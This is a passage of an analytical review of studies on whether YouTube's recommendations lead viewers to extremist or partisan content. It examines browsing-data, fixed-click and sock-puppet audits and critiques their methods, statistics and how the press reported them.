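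Chen and colleagues emphasise that recommendations for these channels often went to subscribers. But subscribers to at least one extremist channel received only 44.7 per cent of the recommendations for extremist channels, and the rest went to people with no known subscription to one. These people also accounted for 51 per cent of the times someone followed such a recommendation, but only 15 per cent of views of extremist videos.

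Recommendations therefore seem to have mattered much more to non-subscribers' viewing than to subscribers'. Non-subscribers' views of extremist videos were nearly six times as likely as subscribers' views to come from a recommendation, and the ratio for alternative channels is similar. This makes sense, because subscribers have other ways to find the videos. Non-subscribers watched so little, however, that the ratio doesn't mean YouTube was sending large numbers of new people to extremist channels. Still, the strong link between subscriptions and viewing is weaker evidence about how people first find a channel than it appears, because by the time someone subscribes they have already found it.

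Nyhan did not think the findings cleared YouTube. He told Dartmouth that the company was hosting these channels for free and "funneling" their videos to subscribers. He told Reason magazine that free hosting and subscriptions were choices the company had made (Wolfe, 2022, *YouTube Algorithms Don't Turn Unsuspecting Masses Into Extremists, New Study Suggests*).

### Arriving from other websites

Many views began outside YouTube. People were on another website immediately before 52.4 per cent of views of alternative channels and 46.6 per cent of views of extremist ones. These figures are somewhat higher than those for 2016 to 2019, partly because Chen and colleagues counted search engines as other websites. They are only a little higher than the 41 or 42 per cent for mainstream news and all other videos, so links from elsewhere are a normal way to reach YouTube.

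Visits to what the paper calls alternative social media came before 9.3 per cent of views of extremist videos. The researchers name Gab and 4chan as examples and suggest that lax moderation may attract extremists to such sites. But in the supplement's list of sites, about two-thirds of this traffic came from Twitchy, a conservative site that collects and comments on posts from Twitter. Most of the rest came from 4chan, and very little from Gab. The sample had so few heavy viewers that one or two people's habits could have produced this pattern.

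The researchers also used these records to compare movement between the two types of channel. An alternative video came immediately before 3.8 per cent of extremist views, while an extremist video came immediately before only 0.8 per cent of alternative views. They concluded that people rarely moved from more to less extreme videos in this way. But alternative channels had almost six times as many views as extremist channels, so the two percentages are shares of very different totals. Movement was about equally rare in both directions. Out of every 100,000 video views, about 19 were moves from an alternative video to an extremist one and about 24 were moves the other way.

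### Why the count is a lower bound

Chen and colleagues say that their count of rabbit holes should be read as a lower bound, so the true number was probably higher. The extension recorded nothing on phones or in other browsers, and heavy viewers of fringe channels are hard to recruit. The people most likely to follow recommendations to such channels may also have done so before 2019 and subscribed, in which case the third and fourth conditions would have excluded most of their clicks by 2020.

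Caleb Cain's case shows how much this could matter. The extremist list includes Stefan Molyneux, so if the extension had been running on Cain's computer in 2014, it could have counted the self-help video that he remembered YouTube recommending. If Cain had then subscribed to Molyneux's channel, recommendations for other extremist channels would no longer have met the fourth condition. If he had installed the extension two years later, it might have found no rabbit hole and recorded him only as watching channels he had chosen.

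There are two further reasons to think the count is low. It covers only the suggestions beside videos, not those on the homepage. The extension also saved only about 464,000 pages (8.3 million recommendations at an average of 17.9 per page), although participants watched almost 1.1 million videos. The researchers could tell that someone had followed a recommendation only if the extension had saved the page it was on. If they divided by all visits, as the paper says, the true percentages could be more than twice as high.

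The records of which page came before each video give a rough upper limit for the second condition. An ordinary video came immediately before at least 10 per cent of alternative and extremist views. Including moves from alternative to extremist videos, about 0.37 per cent of all views came directly after a video from a less extreme type of channel. The researchers identified a recommendation behind such a move in only 0.07 per cent of all views, which is probably too low. But 0.37 per cent is too high for sidebar recommendations, because some people will have clicked on a link in a video's description or opened a video they already had in mind.

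Other errors would make the count too high. If a person subscribed to an extremist channel but didn't open any of its videos during the study, the researchers would have treated them as a non-subscriber, and could have counted a rabbit hole that should have failed the fourth condition. Harmless videos on listed channels, perhaps including the one about ancient Ireland, also add to the total. These errors are probably smaller than those from the missing phones and pages, but they mean the count isn't a strict minimum.

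### Three per cent of a very large number

The share of visits, 0.01 per cent, makes rabbit holes look almost nonexistent, mainly because people watch so many videos about other things. The share of people, 3.0 per cent, is easier to relate to the original worry about how many people YouTube leads to extreme channels. About one participant in six watched any alternative or extremist video, so the 3.0 per cent is nearly a fifth of those who did.

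Stanford Internet Observatory's *Study Finds Extremist YouTube Content Mainly Viewed by Those Seeking it Out* points out that 3 per cent is a small share of a massive audience. About 247 million Americans regularly use YouTube, according to Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*. If the sample were typical of them, 3 per cent would be about 7.4 million people in five months. For extremist channels alone, 1 per cent would be about 2.5 million, although the margin of error runs from 0.7 to 4.4 million.

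These are estimates of how many people followed such a recommendation at least once, not of how many became extremists. The 35 or so people in the study who followed one did so about three times each. Most people who click on one video about ancient Ireland or election fraud presumably go back to what they were watching before. But if one in a thousand of the 7.4 million became a committed follower, that would be 7,400 people, and a sample of 1,181 would be very unlikely to include any of them. The study can therefore show that this kind of rabbit hole was not a common experience in 2020, but it provides little evidence on whether YouTube radicalised a small number of people.

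The study also can't show whether rabbit holes were more common before YouTube's changes in 2019. Chen and colleagues suggest that they were rare in 2020 "possibly due to" those changes. Techdirt's *Yet Another Study Debunks The ‘YouTube’s Algorithm Drives People To Extremism’ Argument* (2023) objected that Hosseinmardi and colleagues had found the same thing in data going back to 2016. The objection is only partly fair, because those earlier data didn't include recommendations. But Chen and colleagues have no data from before the changes, so their explanation is a guess.

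### The earlier report

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues had published higher figures in February 2021 in *Exposure to Alternative & Extremist Content on YouTube*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred. In that report, 22.1 per cent of participants had watched an alternative channel and 9.2 per cent an extremist one, compared with 15.4 and 6.1 per cent in the final paper.

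The researchers used almost the same lists of channels in both reports and followed each person for about the same time, a little over four months. But the earlier figures cover a smaller group of 859 people, from April to October instead of July to December. They also come from the browser's own history, which logs a page as soon as it loads, while the final paper's figures come from the extension's log of the tab that people had in front of them. A video that someone opened in a background tab and never looked at could therefore count in the first report but not in the second. The researchers don't say how much of the gap is due to each difference. In their supplement, Chen and colleagues found that the two kinds of record agreed closely but not perfectly.

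The ADL report also lacked information about how many viewers of alternative and extremist videos had already subscribed to such channels. Beside alternative videos, 37.6 per cent of recommendations led to more alternative videos, and beside extremist videos, 29.3 per cent led to more extremist ones. Beside all other videos, only 1.1 per cent of recommendations led to alternative channels and 0.1 per cent to extremist ones.

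Public accounts of the research changed a great deal between the ADL report and the final paper. ADL (2021) announced the report with the headline that YouTube "Still Amplifies Extremist Content", and according to Dartmouth, a member of Congress cited it at a hearing with the head of Google that March. Reason and Techdirt later presented the final paper as evidence that the fears were overblown. Yet in that paper, 41.1 per cent of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos led to more such videos, a higher share than in the ADL report. Nyhan's own view had changed little. In a 2021 podcast, summarised in Brookings' *Brendan Nyhan on extremist content on YouTube*, he already held that YouTube doesn't push all users towards extreme content but reliably recommends more to people who are watching it.

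Whether that counts against the recommender depends on how a study defines leading people to harmful content. Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) covered 23 studies and placed the ADL report among the 14 that implicated YouTube's recommendations. Its definition included recommending more harmful videos to someone already watching one, but the four conditions in the 2023 paper exclude most such recommendations.

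## Real accounts following fixed clicking rules (Brown and others, 2022)

Chen and colleagues' volunteers clicked on whatever they liked, so their viewing reflected their own tastes as well as YouTube's suggestions. In the same months, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues at New York University ran a study that kept participants' tastes from guiding their clicks. For *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022), they asked people to log in to their own YouTube accounts and follow twenty recommendations by an assigned rule. They found a small difference between what liberals and conservatives were offered, very few rabbit holes, and a slight drift to the right for everyone. Their revised version, *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2026), changes the result on the difference between liberals and conservatives and uses "rabbit hole" in a new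 sense.

### Twenty clicks

*Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the same project, so it describes the procedure in detail. The researchers advertised on Facebook for Americans who had a YouTube account and used the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. Participants took part in the first two weeks of October 2020 or between 29 October and 9 December, and received a $5 gift card. They installed a browser extension that saved the recommendations, usually about twenty, on each page they opened.

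The researchers gave each person a link to a starting video, picked at random from a list of about 25. Fifteen were political, from across the spectrum, and the rest covered subjects such as music, gaming and sport. Each person was also told to always click on the recommendation in one position, chosen at random from first to fifth. Someone given the third position clicked on the third recommendation beside the starting video, then the third beside the next video, and so on for twenty clicks. They skipped only advertisements, films for rent and YouTube's automatic playlists. Bisbee and colleagues used the saved pages to check whether people had followed their rule, and dropped those who hadn't.

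The rule fixes only the position of the click. If YouTube shows a conservative a Fox News clip and a liberal a CNN clip in that position, they are watching different videos after one step. The next suggestions depend on both the video and the account, so a small difference at the start could grow.

The 2022 results cover 527 people who followed fixed rules. Bisbee and colleagues give a total of 709 people for the project, including some who could click on whatever interested them most. The 2026 version compares free choice with the fixed rules. It reports 1,639 recruits from the same autumn, a higher number perhaps because it includes people who never finished.

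### Scoring videos with Reddit

The researchers used Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, to place videos on a scale from liberal to conservative. According to their Brookings article, they collected the YouTube links posted in 1,230 political subreddits between the end of 2011 and June 2021, and removed posts that members had voted down. They assumed that people in a conservative subreddit mostly share and approve of conservative videos.

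A statistical technique called correspondence analysis starts with a table that has a row for every video and a column for every subreddit. It then arranges the videos along a single line, placing those popular in the same subreddits as close together as it can. The technique uses no information about the videos' politics, but the researchers interpret the line as ideology, with liberal videos towards −2 and conservative ones towards +2. Many of the videos that YouTube recommended to the volunteers had never appeared in these subreddits, so the researchers trained a language model, BERT, to predict a video's score from its title, tags and description.

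A video's score therefore reflects who shares it, or who shares videos with similar descriptions. This method makes sense for a campaign speech but much less sense for a guitar lesson, and the researchers applied it to every video that YouTube recommended, whether or not it was political.

### What liberals and conservatives were offered

In the last five of the twenty steps, YouTube recommended slightly more liberal videos to liberals and slightly more conservative ones to conservatives. The gap was statistically significant but very small, and most of the videos recommended to the two groups fell within the same range of ideology scores. Because participants followed fixed rules instead of choosing what to click, Brown and colleagues concluded that the algorithm itself was pushing people into mild echo chambers.

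In the revised version, Brown and colleagues instead report that Republicans received more conservative recommendations than other people only when users could choose what to click. The difference disappeared under the fixed rules, so the echo chambers seem to come mainly from users' choices. The comparison also changed, from liberals against conservatives to Republicans against everyone else, which may explain some of the change in the result. Either way, a person's general politics had a small or undetectable effect on the sidebar recommendations.

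What people were watching affected their recommendations far more than their account did. Whether or not they chose videos freely, the ideology of the current video strongly predicted the ideology of the next recommendations. The two most recent videos mattered most, and the influence of earlier ones faded quickly. This explains how free choice could produce a gap between Republicans and Democrats when the account alone did not. A Republican who picks a conservative video gets more conservative suggestions beside it, and so does a Democrat whose assigned rule leads to one.

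YouTube still seems to have used what it knew about its viewers. Bisbee and colleagues counted the recommendations about election fraud shown to people who followed fixed rules from 29 October onwards, and compared the counts with how worried each person was that fraudulent ballots were being counted. Of about 410 recommendations per person, around four were about election fraud for the least worried people and around twelve for the most worried. The relationship weakened but persisted when they controlled for party, age, education and other characteristics.

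Some of those videos refuted Donald Trump's claims. When the researchers had people label the videos, refutations were more common than endorsements at every level of worry, although the most worried received a larger share of endorsements than the least worried. YouTube had by then removed thousands of videos that endorsed the claims, so the true share of endorsements may have been higher. Bisbee and colleagues also did not control for subscriptions, so some people may have received fraud videos because channels they already followed had started to make them.

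Eight extra videos in 410 are too few to change an average left-right score much, particularly if some come from mainstream news. So both findings can be right, because the sidebar could show Republicans and Democrats much the same mix overall while showing people who doubted the election three times as many videos about it.

### Fourteen people

To look for rabbit holes, Brown and colleagues checked whether the recommendations along each person's path became both more extreme and less varied. They counted someone as having ended up in a rabbit hole if their recommendations were more liberal, or more conservative, than 95 per cent of all recommendations in the study, and had a variance below 0.4. Fourteen of the 527 people (2.7 per cent) met this definition.

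The 95 per cent threshold marks off the most conservative 5 per cent of what YouTube recommended, however extreme or moderate that content was. If YouTube had recommended only network news, the most conservative 5 per cent of it would still have been beyond the threshold. The threshold would also have moved right if YouTube had pushed everyone a long way to the right. In the Brookings article, the researchers give "more conservative than Fox News" as an example of what they were looking for, which covers much ordinary conservative commentary.

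The definition does not guarantee a certain number of rabbit holes. By construction, one recommendation in ten lies beyond one threshold or the other, but a person is in a rabbit hole only if the average of their recommendations does. If YouTube had drawn everyone's recommendations at random from the whole pool, the average of any twenty would almost never have been that far out. The fourteen people therefore saw an unusually one-sided selection, though not necessarily a very narrow one, since a variance of 0.4 is a standard deviation of about 0.63 on a scale only four points wide.

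The percentage is also uncertain because there were so few cases. Even if the volunteers had been a random sample of YouTube users, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 4.4 per cent. The percentage is close to the 3.0 per cent in Chen and colleagues' study only by coincidence, because their four conditions concern clicks that people chose to make on particular lists of channels. Megan Brown, the study's first author, told The Markup that the young man in Kevin Roose's article was an outlier, but "a very concerning outlier", given how many people use YouTube.

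In the 2026 version, Brown and colleagues report "strong evidence" of content rabbit holes, but they now use that term for the tendency to recommend videos similar to the current one, whether or not they are more extreme. They use "radicalisation pathway" for a path that grows both more extreme and narrower, and they found no such pathways on average.

### A drift to the right for everyone

The third result, which the researchers had not expected, was that the average score moved to the right as people followed the recommendations, whatever their own politics. The shift was modest, but it was much larger than the gap between liberals and conservatives. Brown told The Markup that people ended up at around "The Wall Street Journal level of conservative". The range of recommendations also narrowed, though the Brookings article describes this change as minimal.

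Everyone can move a little to the right without many people ending up far to the right. Suppose that, before any drift, the average scores of people's recommendations follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that a rabbit hole begins at 1.2. About one person in 740 is then past that point. If everyone moves 0.2 to the right, that rises to only about one person in 160.

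That is still more than four times as many as before. So a small drift in the average can multiply the number of people past the threshold, even when they remain rare. With these invented numbers, a study of 527 people would include, on average, about one person past the threshold without the drift and about three with it, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

The drift may also have a fairly dull explanation. If each recommendation resembles the current video but sits slightly closer to some typical level, the path gradually loses its connection to the starting video. In its simplest form, this is

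next score = m + b × (current score − m)

where *m* is the typical level and *b*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the next video resembles the current one. Take *m* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.8. A person who starts from a liberal video at −1 reaches −0.06 after five clicks and 0.38 after twenty. A person who starts at +1.5 moves to the left and reaches 0.41. If the starting videos are balanced around zero, the average moves right and the range narrows, even though every suggestion is similar to the video beside it.

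This is only an illustration, but it fits the pattern in the 2026 version fairly well. It doesn't explain why the typical level would be to the right of centre. In the Brookings article, the researchers give two possible explanations but could not tell which was right. YouTube's library might be balanced and the algorithm might favour conservative videos, or the library might lean conservative and the algorithm might recommend a representative sample of it.

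Heuer and colleagues' German audit found that chains of recommendations moved away from politics towards popular entertainment. If the same happened here, and the language model tended to score music or sport slightly right of centre, some of the drift would have nothing to do with politics. The timing may also have contributed. More than half of the fifty videos most typical of Bisbee and colleagues' election-fraud topic came from one channel, NewsNOW from Fox. In a quieter year, a channel like that might have had much less material for YouTube to recommend.

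### Who took part, and for how long

The 527 volunteers were willing to install a university's software for $5. Most were young, well-educated Democrats, although about a third were Republicans. In Chen and colleagues' study, 6.1 per cent of participants watched an extremist channel at least once. If the same share applied here, about 32 volunteers had recently watched one, though the number was probably lower. The results are informative about what YouTube offered ordinary users, but the averages would barely change if YouTube treated those 32 people very differently.

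Twenty clicks in one sitting would also miss a change that builds up over months of viewing, though they would detect the kind of chain that Tufekci described. The task covered the top of the sidebar and not the homepage, where a viewer's history counts for more. Bisbee and colleagues add that people rarely stayed long on any video, which they use to argue that the task didn't change anyone's beliefs about the election. The short viewing times may also have weakened the test, because YouTube's recommender learns partly from how long people watch, and a viewer who was getting hooked would watch for longer.

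The scores also measure whether a video leans left or right, not how extreme it is. A dry lecture that only conservatives share could score as more conservative than a conspiracy video shared on both sides. The scores are particularly weak at separating the right from the far right. When the researchers later compared a version of them with the channel labels from Hosseinmardi and colleagues' browsing study, channels labelled right and far right had similar distributions of scores. The scores might therefore have barely changed when recommendations led from a conservative commentator to a white nationalist.

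## Sock puppets given political histories (Haroon and others, Ibrahim and others, 2023)

Researchers can choose a sock puppet's viewing history, whereas the volunteers in Brown and colleagues' study logged in with the histories they already had.

Whittaker, Looney and colleagues (2021), in *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, tried this with three YouTube accounts in January and February 2019. They subscribed all three to the same 20 channels, ten of them far-right and ten about apolitical subjects such as sport and the weather. For the first week, the accounts did nothing but open the homepage twice a day. Then one account began to watch ten videos on each visit, seven from the far-right channels and three from the apolitical ones. Another watched seven apolitical videos and three far-right ones, and the third stayed inactive.

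The researchers sorted by hand the 1,443 videos that YouTube recommended. They called a video extreme if it justified violence or dehumanised a group, and fringe if it was radical but did neither. The account that watched mostly far-right videos became twice as likely to receive extreme recommendations and 1.39 times as likely to receive fringe ones. YouTube also placed extreme videos higher on the homepage, at a median position of 5, compared with 10 for moderate videos.

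The same experiment on Reddit found no significant effect. On Gab, a social network that hosts a lot of far-right material, Whittaker and colleagues compared the site's timelines and again found no promotion of extreme posts. They didn't train accounts there, so the result can't show whether Gab responds to what a person reads.

The YouTube result is suggestive at best, because the experiment used only one account for each of three viewing habits and only 85 extreme videos appeared among all three. It shows that YouTube offers more far-right videos to a subscriber who watches them, as Chen and colleagues later found with real people. Because the accounts already subscribed to the far-right channels, it does not show that YouTube introduces anyone to such videos.

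### A hundred thousand puppets

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They trained 100,000 sock puppets, each a separate automated browser, in five groups: very left, left, centre, right and very right. Each puppet played 30 seconds of each of 100 videos chosen at random from its group's collection. The videos came from politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists.

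The puppets did not log in, because Google requires a phone number for each new account. YouTube could still recognise each one by its cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser.

After the training, each puppet opened the YouTube homepage and saved the recommendations. It then opened a seed video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times, as a viewer with autoplay on would. The researchers call this sequence a trail. The audit took place in 2021 and 2022, according to UC Davis' announcement of the study, *YouTube Video Recommendations Lead to More Extremist Content for Right-Leaning Users*.

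In training, the puppets watched 23,735 different videos from 1,256 channels, for a total of 9.9 million viewings. Using so many puppets almost eliminates random error, so even a tiny difference between groups will be statistically significant, but it doesn't make the viewing histories more realistic.

### Scoring a video by who tweets it

To estimate a video's politics, Haroon and colleagues looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They started with a list of "landmarks", well-known accounts that are clearly on the left or the right. For each video, they found the people who had tweeted it and counted how many left-wing landmarks (L) and right-wing landmarks (R) those people followed. The video's slant is

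slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

which runs from −1 to +1. If the people who tweeted a video follow 45 right-wing landmarks and 15 left-wing ones, its slant is 30/60, or 0.5. A video counts as very right from 0.6 upwards, which means that at least 80 per cent of the landmarks are right-wing. It counts as centre if the right-wing share is between 40 and 60 per cent. The researchers gave no score to videos with 12 landmarks or fewer.

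This method scores each video separately, whereas most earlier studies gave every video on a channel the same label. The difference can matter a lot for a broadcaster with varied output. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers mention several CNN videos favourable to Trump or hostile to Obama that their method correctly placed on the right.

But the slant, like the Reddit scores in Brown and colleagues' study, reflects who shares a video, not how extreme it is. So "very right" means strongly partisan, and includes a lot of ordinary Republican politics.

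### What appeared on the homepage

YouTube's homepage recommendations closely matched the political histories the sock puppets had been given. The table shows the results for the first recommendation and for the first eight, which is about how many a person sees without scrolling.

| Recommended videos | Very-left puppets | Very-right puppets |
|---|---|---|
| First recommendation: same group | 58.0% | 65.5% |
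| First recommendation: same side | 77.0% | 81.7% |
| First recommendation: opposite side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| First eight: same group | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| First eight: same side | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| First eight: opposite side | 23.0% | 14.3% |

Both groups mostly received videos from their own side, and the very-right puppets did so more often. Both also received some videos from the other side, although they had watched none from it. The percentages presumably cover only videos with a slant score, so they don't show how many nonpolitical videos, such as music or cookery, appeared.

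For puppets trained on centrist videos, 44.4 per cent of first recommendations leaned right and 30.1 per cent were centrist, so about 25 per cent leaned left. Haroon and colleagues take this as one sign of a right-wing bias in the algorithm. They also trained a small extra group of just over thirty puppets on 40 per cent very-left, 40 per cent very-right and 20 per cent centrist videos. These puppets' homepages leaned heavily to the right, which the researchers take as another sign of the bias.

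They also trained puppets on a single news channel, either Fox News or MSNBC. The first recommendation almost always matched the channel's politics, but only about one recommendation in eight came from the channel itself. YouTube seems to have responded to the channel's politics or its audience's tastes, and not just recommended more videos from the same channel.

### The 37 per cent increase

The study's most widely quoted figure is a 37 per cent increase in very-right recommendations to very-right puppets along the trail. *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (Iyer, 2023) repeated it as an increase in the puppets' chances of getting such recommendations the longer they engaged with YouTube. The figure is a relative increase, not a rise of 37 percentage points, and it does not describe a steady climb.

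The number is a ratio. The researchers divided the share of very-right videos at each step by the share among the seed videos:

exposure at step d = share of very-right videos at step d / share of very-right videos at the start

The published article gives only the ratios, but the 2022 preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, makes it possible to work out the shares. There the researchers drew the seed videos evenly from the five political groups, so one seed in five was very right, whatever the puppet's training. With the ratios for very-right puppets, this gives:

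| Point on the trail | Ratio | Very-right share |
|---|---|---|
| Seed video | 1 | 20% |
| First recommendation | 1.7 | about 34% |
| Twentieth recommendation | 1.37 | about 27% |

So the 37 per cent increase is a rise of about seven percentage points, from 20 to 27 per cent, and all of it came with the first recommendation. Very-right videos were less common at the end of the trail than just after the seed video, although Haroon and colleagues say the overall pattern points to a further increase.

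The researchers assigned the seed at random, so four out of five trails by puppets that had watched only very-right videos began with some other kind of video. From the first recommendation, the share of very-right videos was higher than it had been among the seeds. That is evidence that YouTube personalises its recommendations, but not that they become more partisan the longer someone follows them. After 20 recommendations, these puppets were getting a less partisan selection than on their homepages, where 48 per cent of the first eight videos were very right.

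### Did the videos become more extreme?

Haroon and colleagues also tested whether the partisan videos themselves became more extreme. Between the start and the end of the trail, the average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right videos and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. The researchers call these changes statistically significant but too small to matter much.

These differences in slant are small. Under the slant formula, 0.77 means that 88.5 per cent of the landmarks are right-wing, and 0.79 means 89.5 per cent are. For the very-left videos, the left-wing share rose from 87.5 to 89.5 per cent.

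But the test could not have detected a classic rabbit hole, because for each group of puppets the researchers averaged only the videos in that group's own category. For the very-right puppets they used only videos that scored at least 0.6, and for the centrist puppets only videos between −0.2 and +0.2. If YouTube had led the centrist puppets to very-right videos, those videos would have been left out of the average, which would have stayed near zero. So it is not very reassuring that moderate puppets showed no drift on this measure. Movement from the centre to the right would show up only in how the mix of categories changed, or in which channels the videos came from.

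### Recommendations from listed channels

The researchers used a list of 4,150 channels that they call problematic, taken from earlier studies, including those of Ribeiro and colleagues and of Ledwich and Zaitsev. The puppets were not trained on any of these channels. Across all the puppets, the channels' share of up-next recommendations rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, then declined somewhat. Over the whole trail, 36.1 per cent of puppets received at least one recommendation from these channels, including 40 per cent of the very-right group and 32 per cent of the left and centre groups.

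The label covers white nationalists and conspiracy theorists, including QAnon, but also the Intellectual Dark Web, "Anti-SJW" channels, religious conservatives and socialists. A puppet that received one Jordan Peterson lecture in 20 steps counts among the 36.1 per cent. The main results don't separate these types, so they don't measure how often YouTube recommended white nationalists.

The study's design could also explain the rise. Every trail began with a video from a politician, news outlet, pundit or journalist, and by design none of these videos came from the 4,150 listed channels. The trails then spread over nearly 120,000 channels, so almost any movement away from the starting videos would bring in some listed channels. A share of 2.5 per cent isn't obviously high, either. In Chen and colleagues' study, real people gave 3.5 per cent of their views to alternative and extremist channels,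 which overlap a good deal with this list.

However, the true share may be higher than the researchers measured. They point out that the earlier studies had classified 37.9 per cent of the channels at the first step, whether as problematic or not, but only 21.6 per cent of those at the twentieth. Some of the unclassified channels were probably problematic too, and the decline after the tenth step may only mean that the trails had reached more unclassified channels.

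The paper's footnotes give enough numbers to compare the groups:

| Puppets | Recommendations from listed channels | All recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 17,374 | 1,650,151 | 1.05% |
| Left | 15,132 | 1,634,174 | 0.93% |
| Centre | 16,101 | 1,598,058 | 1.01% |
| Right | 19,239 | 1,560,922 | 1.23% |
| Very right | 22,146 | 1,535,263 | 1.44% |

These shares are too low. A figure that starts at 1.2 per cent, doubles, and stays above its starting level can't average 1.1 per cent, so the totals in the footnote must include recommendations that the other calculation left out, perhaps those on the homepage. The differences between the groups should still be roughly right. Compared with the centrist puppets, the very-right ones received about 40 per cent more of these recommendations and the very-left ones slightly more. Most of the channels on the list lean right.

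The puppets received about 90,000 recommendations from listed channels, an average of 0.9 each. If these had been scattered at random, about 59 per cent of puppets would have received at least one. Only 36 per cent did, and they received two or three each on average. The recommendations were therefore clustered, which fits what Chen and colleagues saw beside alternative and extremist videos.

The university's announcement was much less cautious than the article. UC Davis wrote that recommendations "can lead users down a rabbit hole of extremist political content", whereas Haroon and colleagues call it unlikely that YouTube will steer an average user to more extreme content. They also stress that their puppets accepted every recommendation and that they had no data on how real people respond. Manoel Ribeiro, first author on the study of commenters, praised the audit's scale and quality to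 Iyer but warned that real users "do not blindly follow recommendations".

### From the preprint to the published article

The preprint has a more dramatic title and conclusion than the 2023 paper. The title alludes to Tufekci's essay, and the abstract states that YouTube directs users, especially those on the right, to "ideologically biased and increasingly radical content". In the 2023 paper, the researchers reported no meaningful increase in extremity.

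The preprint and the article give exactly the same numbers of puppets and videos, so the researchers seem to have reanalysed the same recordings. The groups called "left" and "right" in the preprint are "very left" and "very right" in the article. The change in average slant was larger in the preprint but still small, from −0.80 to −0.86 on the left and from 0.78 to 0.83 on the right. In terms of landmarks, the larger shift, on the left, is from 90 to 93 per cent. The conclusion changed mainly because the researchers stopped treating a shift of this size as radicalisation. The test that used the list of problematic channels was new in the article.

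In the preprint, the left-wing puppets' exposure to partisan videos from their own side rose by 32 per cent, almost as much as the right-wing puppets' (37 per cent). In the article, the right-wing figure is the same but the left-wing puppets show no lasting increase. The claim that only the right gets a growing number of partisan recommendations therefore depends on the article's analysis, and its main text doesn't explain the difference. New slant estimates may have moved some of the seed videos into another category, which would change the number that all the later shares are divided by.

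The evidence on centrist puppets also changed. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, their homepages had a median slant of −0.04, very slightly left, and their trails contained more left-leaning than right-leaning videos. The article's figure of 44.4 per cent right-leaning videos covers only the first homepage recommendation, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they make the case for a general right-wing bias look weak.

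The preprint also reports, though the article's main text does not, that training made little difference to the trail when every puppet started from a centrist video. At the point where the groups' distributions of recommendations along the slant scale differed most, the gap between the right-wing and centrist puppets was 6 percentage points, and the gap between the left-wing and centrist ones was 2.5. When each puppet started from a video that matched its training, the gaps were 22.8 and 12.7 points. Most of the difference between trails seems to have come from the seed video. Other researchers have since tested this by varying the training and the seed separately.

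The preprint also describes CenterTube, a program that plays extra videos in the background when a user isn't on YouTube, to bring the average slant of their homepage closer to zero. It worked less well for right-wing users.

### Three hundred and sixty accounts on real phones

A few months before the article by Haroon's group appeared, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) published a study with the opposite headline, *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. They used far fewer puppets but gave each one a new Google account. The puppets ran on 36 identical mobile phones in Abu Dhabi, connected to the internet through the United States, between 13 December 2022 and 3 January 2023.

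The accounts belonged to six groups: Far Left, Left, Center, Anti-Woke, Right and Far Right. These are the categories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues had used for their browsing records, and every video takes the label of its channel. Each account went through three stages:

1. It watched 30 videos from its own group's channels.
2. It watched 30 videos from a group that the researchers assigned, which for most accounts was a different one.
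3. It watched the top recommendation on its homepage, restarted the app, and repeated this 30 times.

After each video, the researchers saved the first 20 recommendations on the homepage. In the first two stages, they chose videos at random but gave popular ones a higher chance and balanced short, medium and long videos.

After just one video, 78 per cent of the labelled homepage recommendations for Left accounts came from Left channels, and 70 per cent of those for Anti-Woke accounts came from Anti-Woke channels. The figures were lower at the extremes, at 43 per cent for the Far Left and 50 per cent for the Far Right, partly because YouTube mixed in videos from the milder group on the same side. The study's most important finding for the rabbit hole claim is that accounts that watched Right videos received almost no Far Right recommendations, and accounts that watched Left videos received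 almost no Far Left ones.

### Escaping a political history

In the second stage, Ibrahim and colleagues measured how many videos an account had to watch before its homepage recommendations changed. They counted an account as having escaped its first group once the homepage recommended more videos from the new group than from the old one, and continued to do so for the rest of the stage.

| Change | Videos needed, on average |
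|---|---|
| Far Left to Far Right | 29 |
| Far Right to Far Left | 2 |
| Left to Right | not reached after 30 |
| Right to Left | 1 |
| Left to Far Left | 27 |
| Far Left to Left | 2 |

An account with a Far Right history had to watch an average of only 1.2 videos from another group to escape Far Right recommendations. Accounts with Left, Center, Anti-Woke and Right histories all failed to enter Far Right recommendations, even after watching 30 Far Right videos. Left and Center recommendations were the hardest to escape and the easiest to enter.

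In the third stage, when the accounts followed YouTube's suggestions, most of the movement was towards the Center. The Left attracted the next largest number, followed by the Anti-Woke and Right groups, and then the two extremes. The researchers concluded that YouTube pulls people away from both extremes, but more strongly from the Far Right.

They considered two other explanations for the difference. One was that the Far Right had fewer videos to recommend, but in their collection it had more videos and more views than the Far Left. The other was that the news at the time favoured the left, but the difference was still there when they repeated the test on the two extremes six months later.

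They also checked whether YouTube might be avoiding misinformation rather than right-wing politics. They used a language model to compare the titles and transcripts of millions of videos with 17,689 headlines that the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact had rated false or unfounded. Only 0.05 per cent of the videos matched a headline, even on the looser of two thresholds, and the rate was similar in all six groups, so the researchers rejected this explanation.

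The check seems too weak for that. An hour of talk will rarely resemble a one-line headline closely, even if the speaker repeats the false claim several times. YouTube's policies also cover more than false news. By this time it had banned videos that assert a group's superiority, and it had spent almost four years reducing recommendations of borderline content. A white nationalist channel can break these rules, or come close, without repeating anything a fact-checker has examined. Rules against racial supremacism will affect the Far Right more than the Far Left, even if YouTube applies them equally.

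### Is the algorithm left-leaning?

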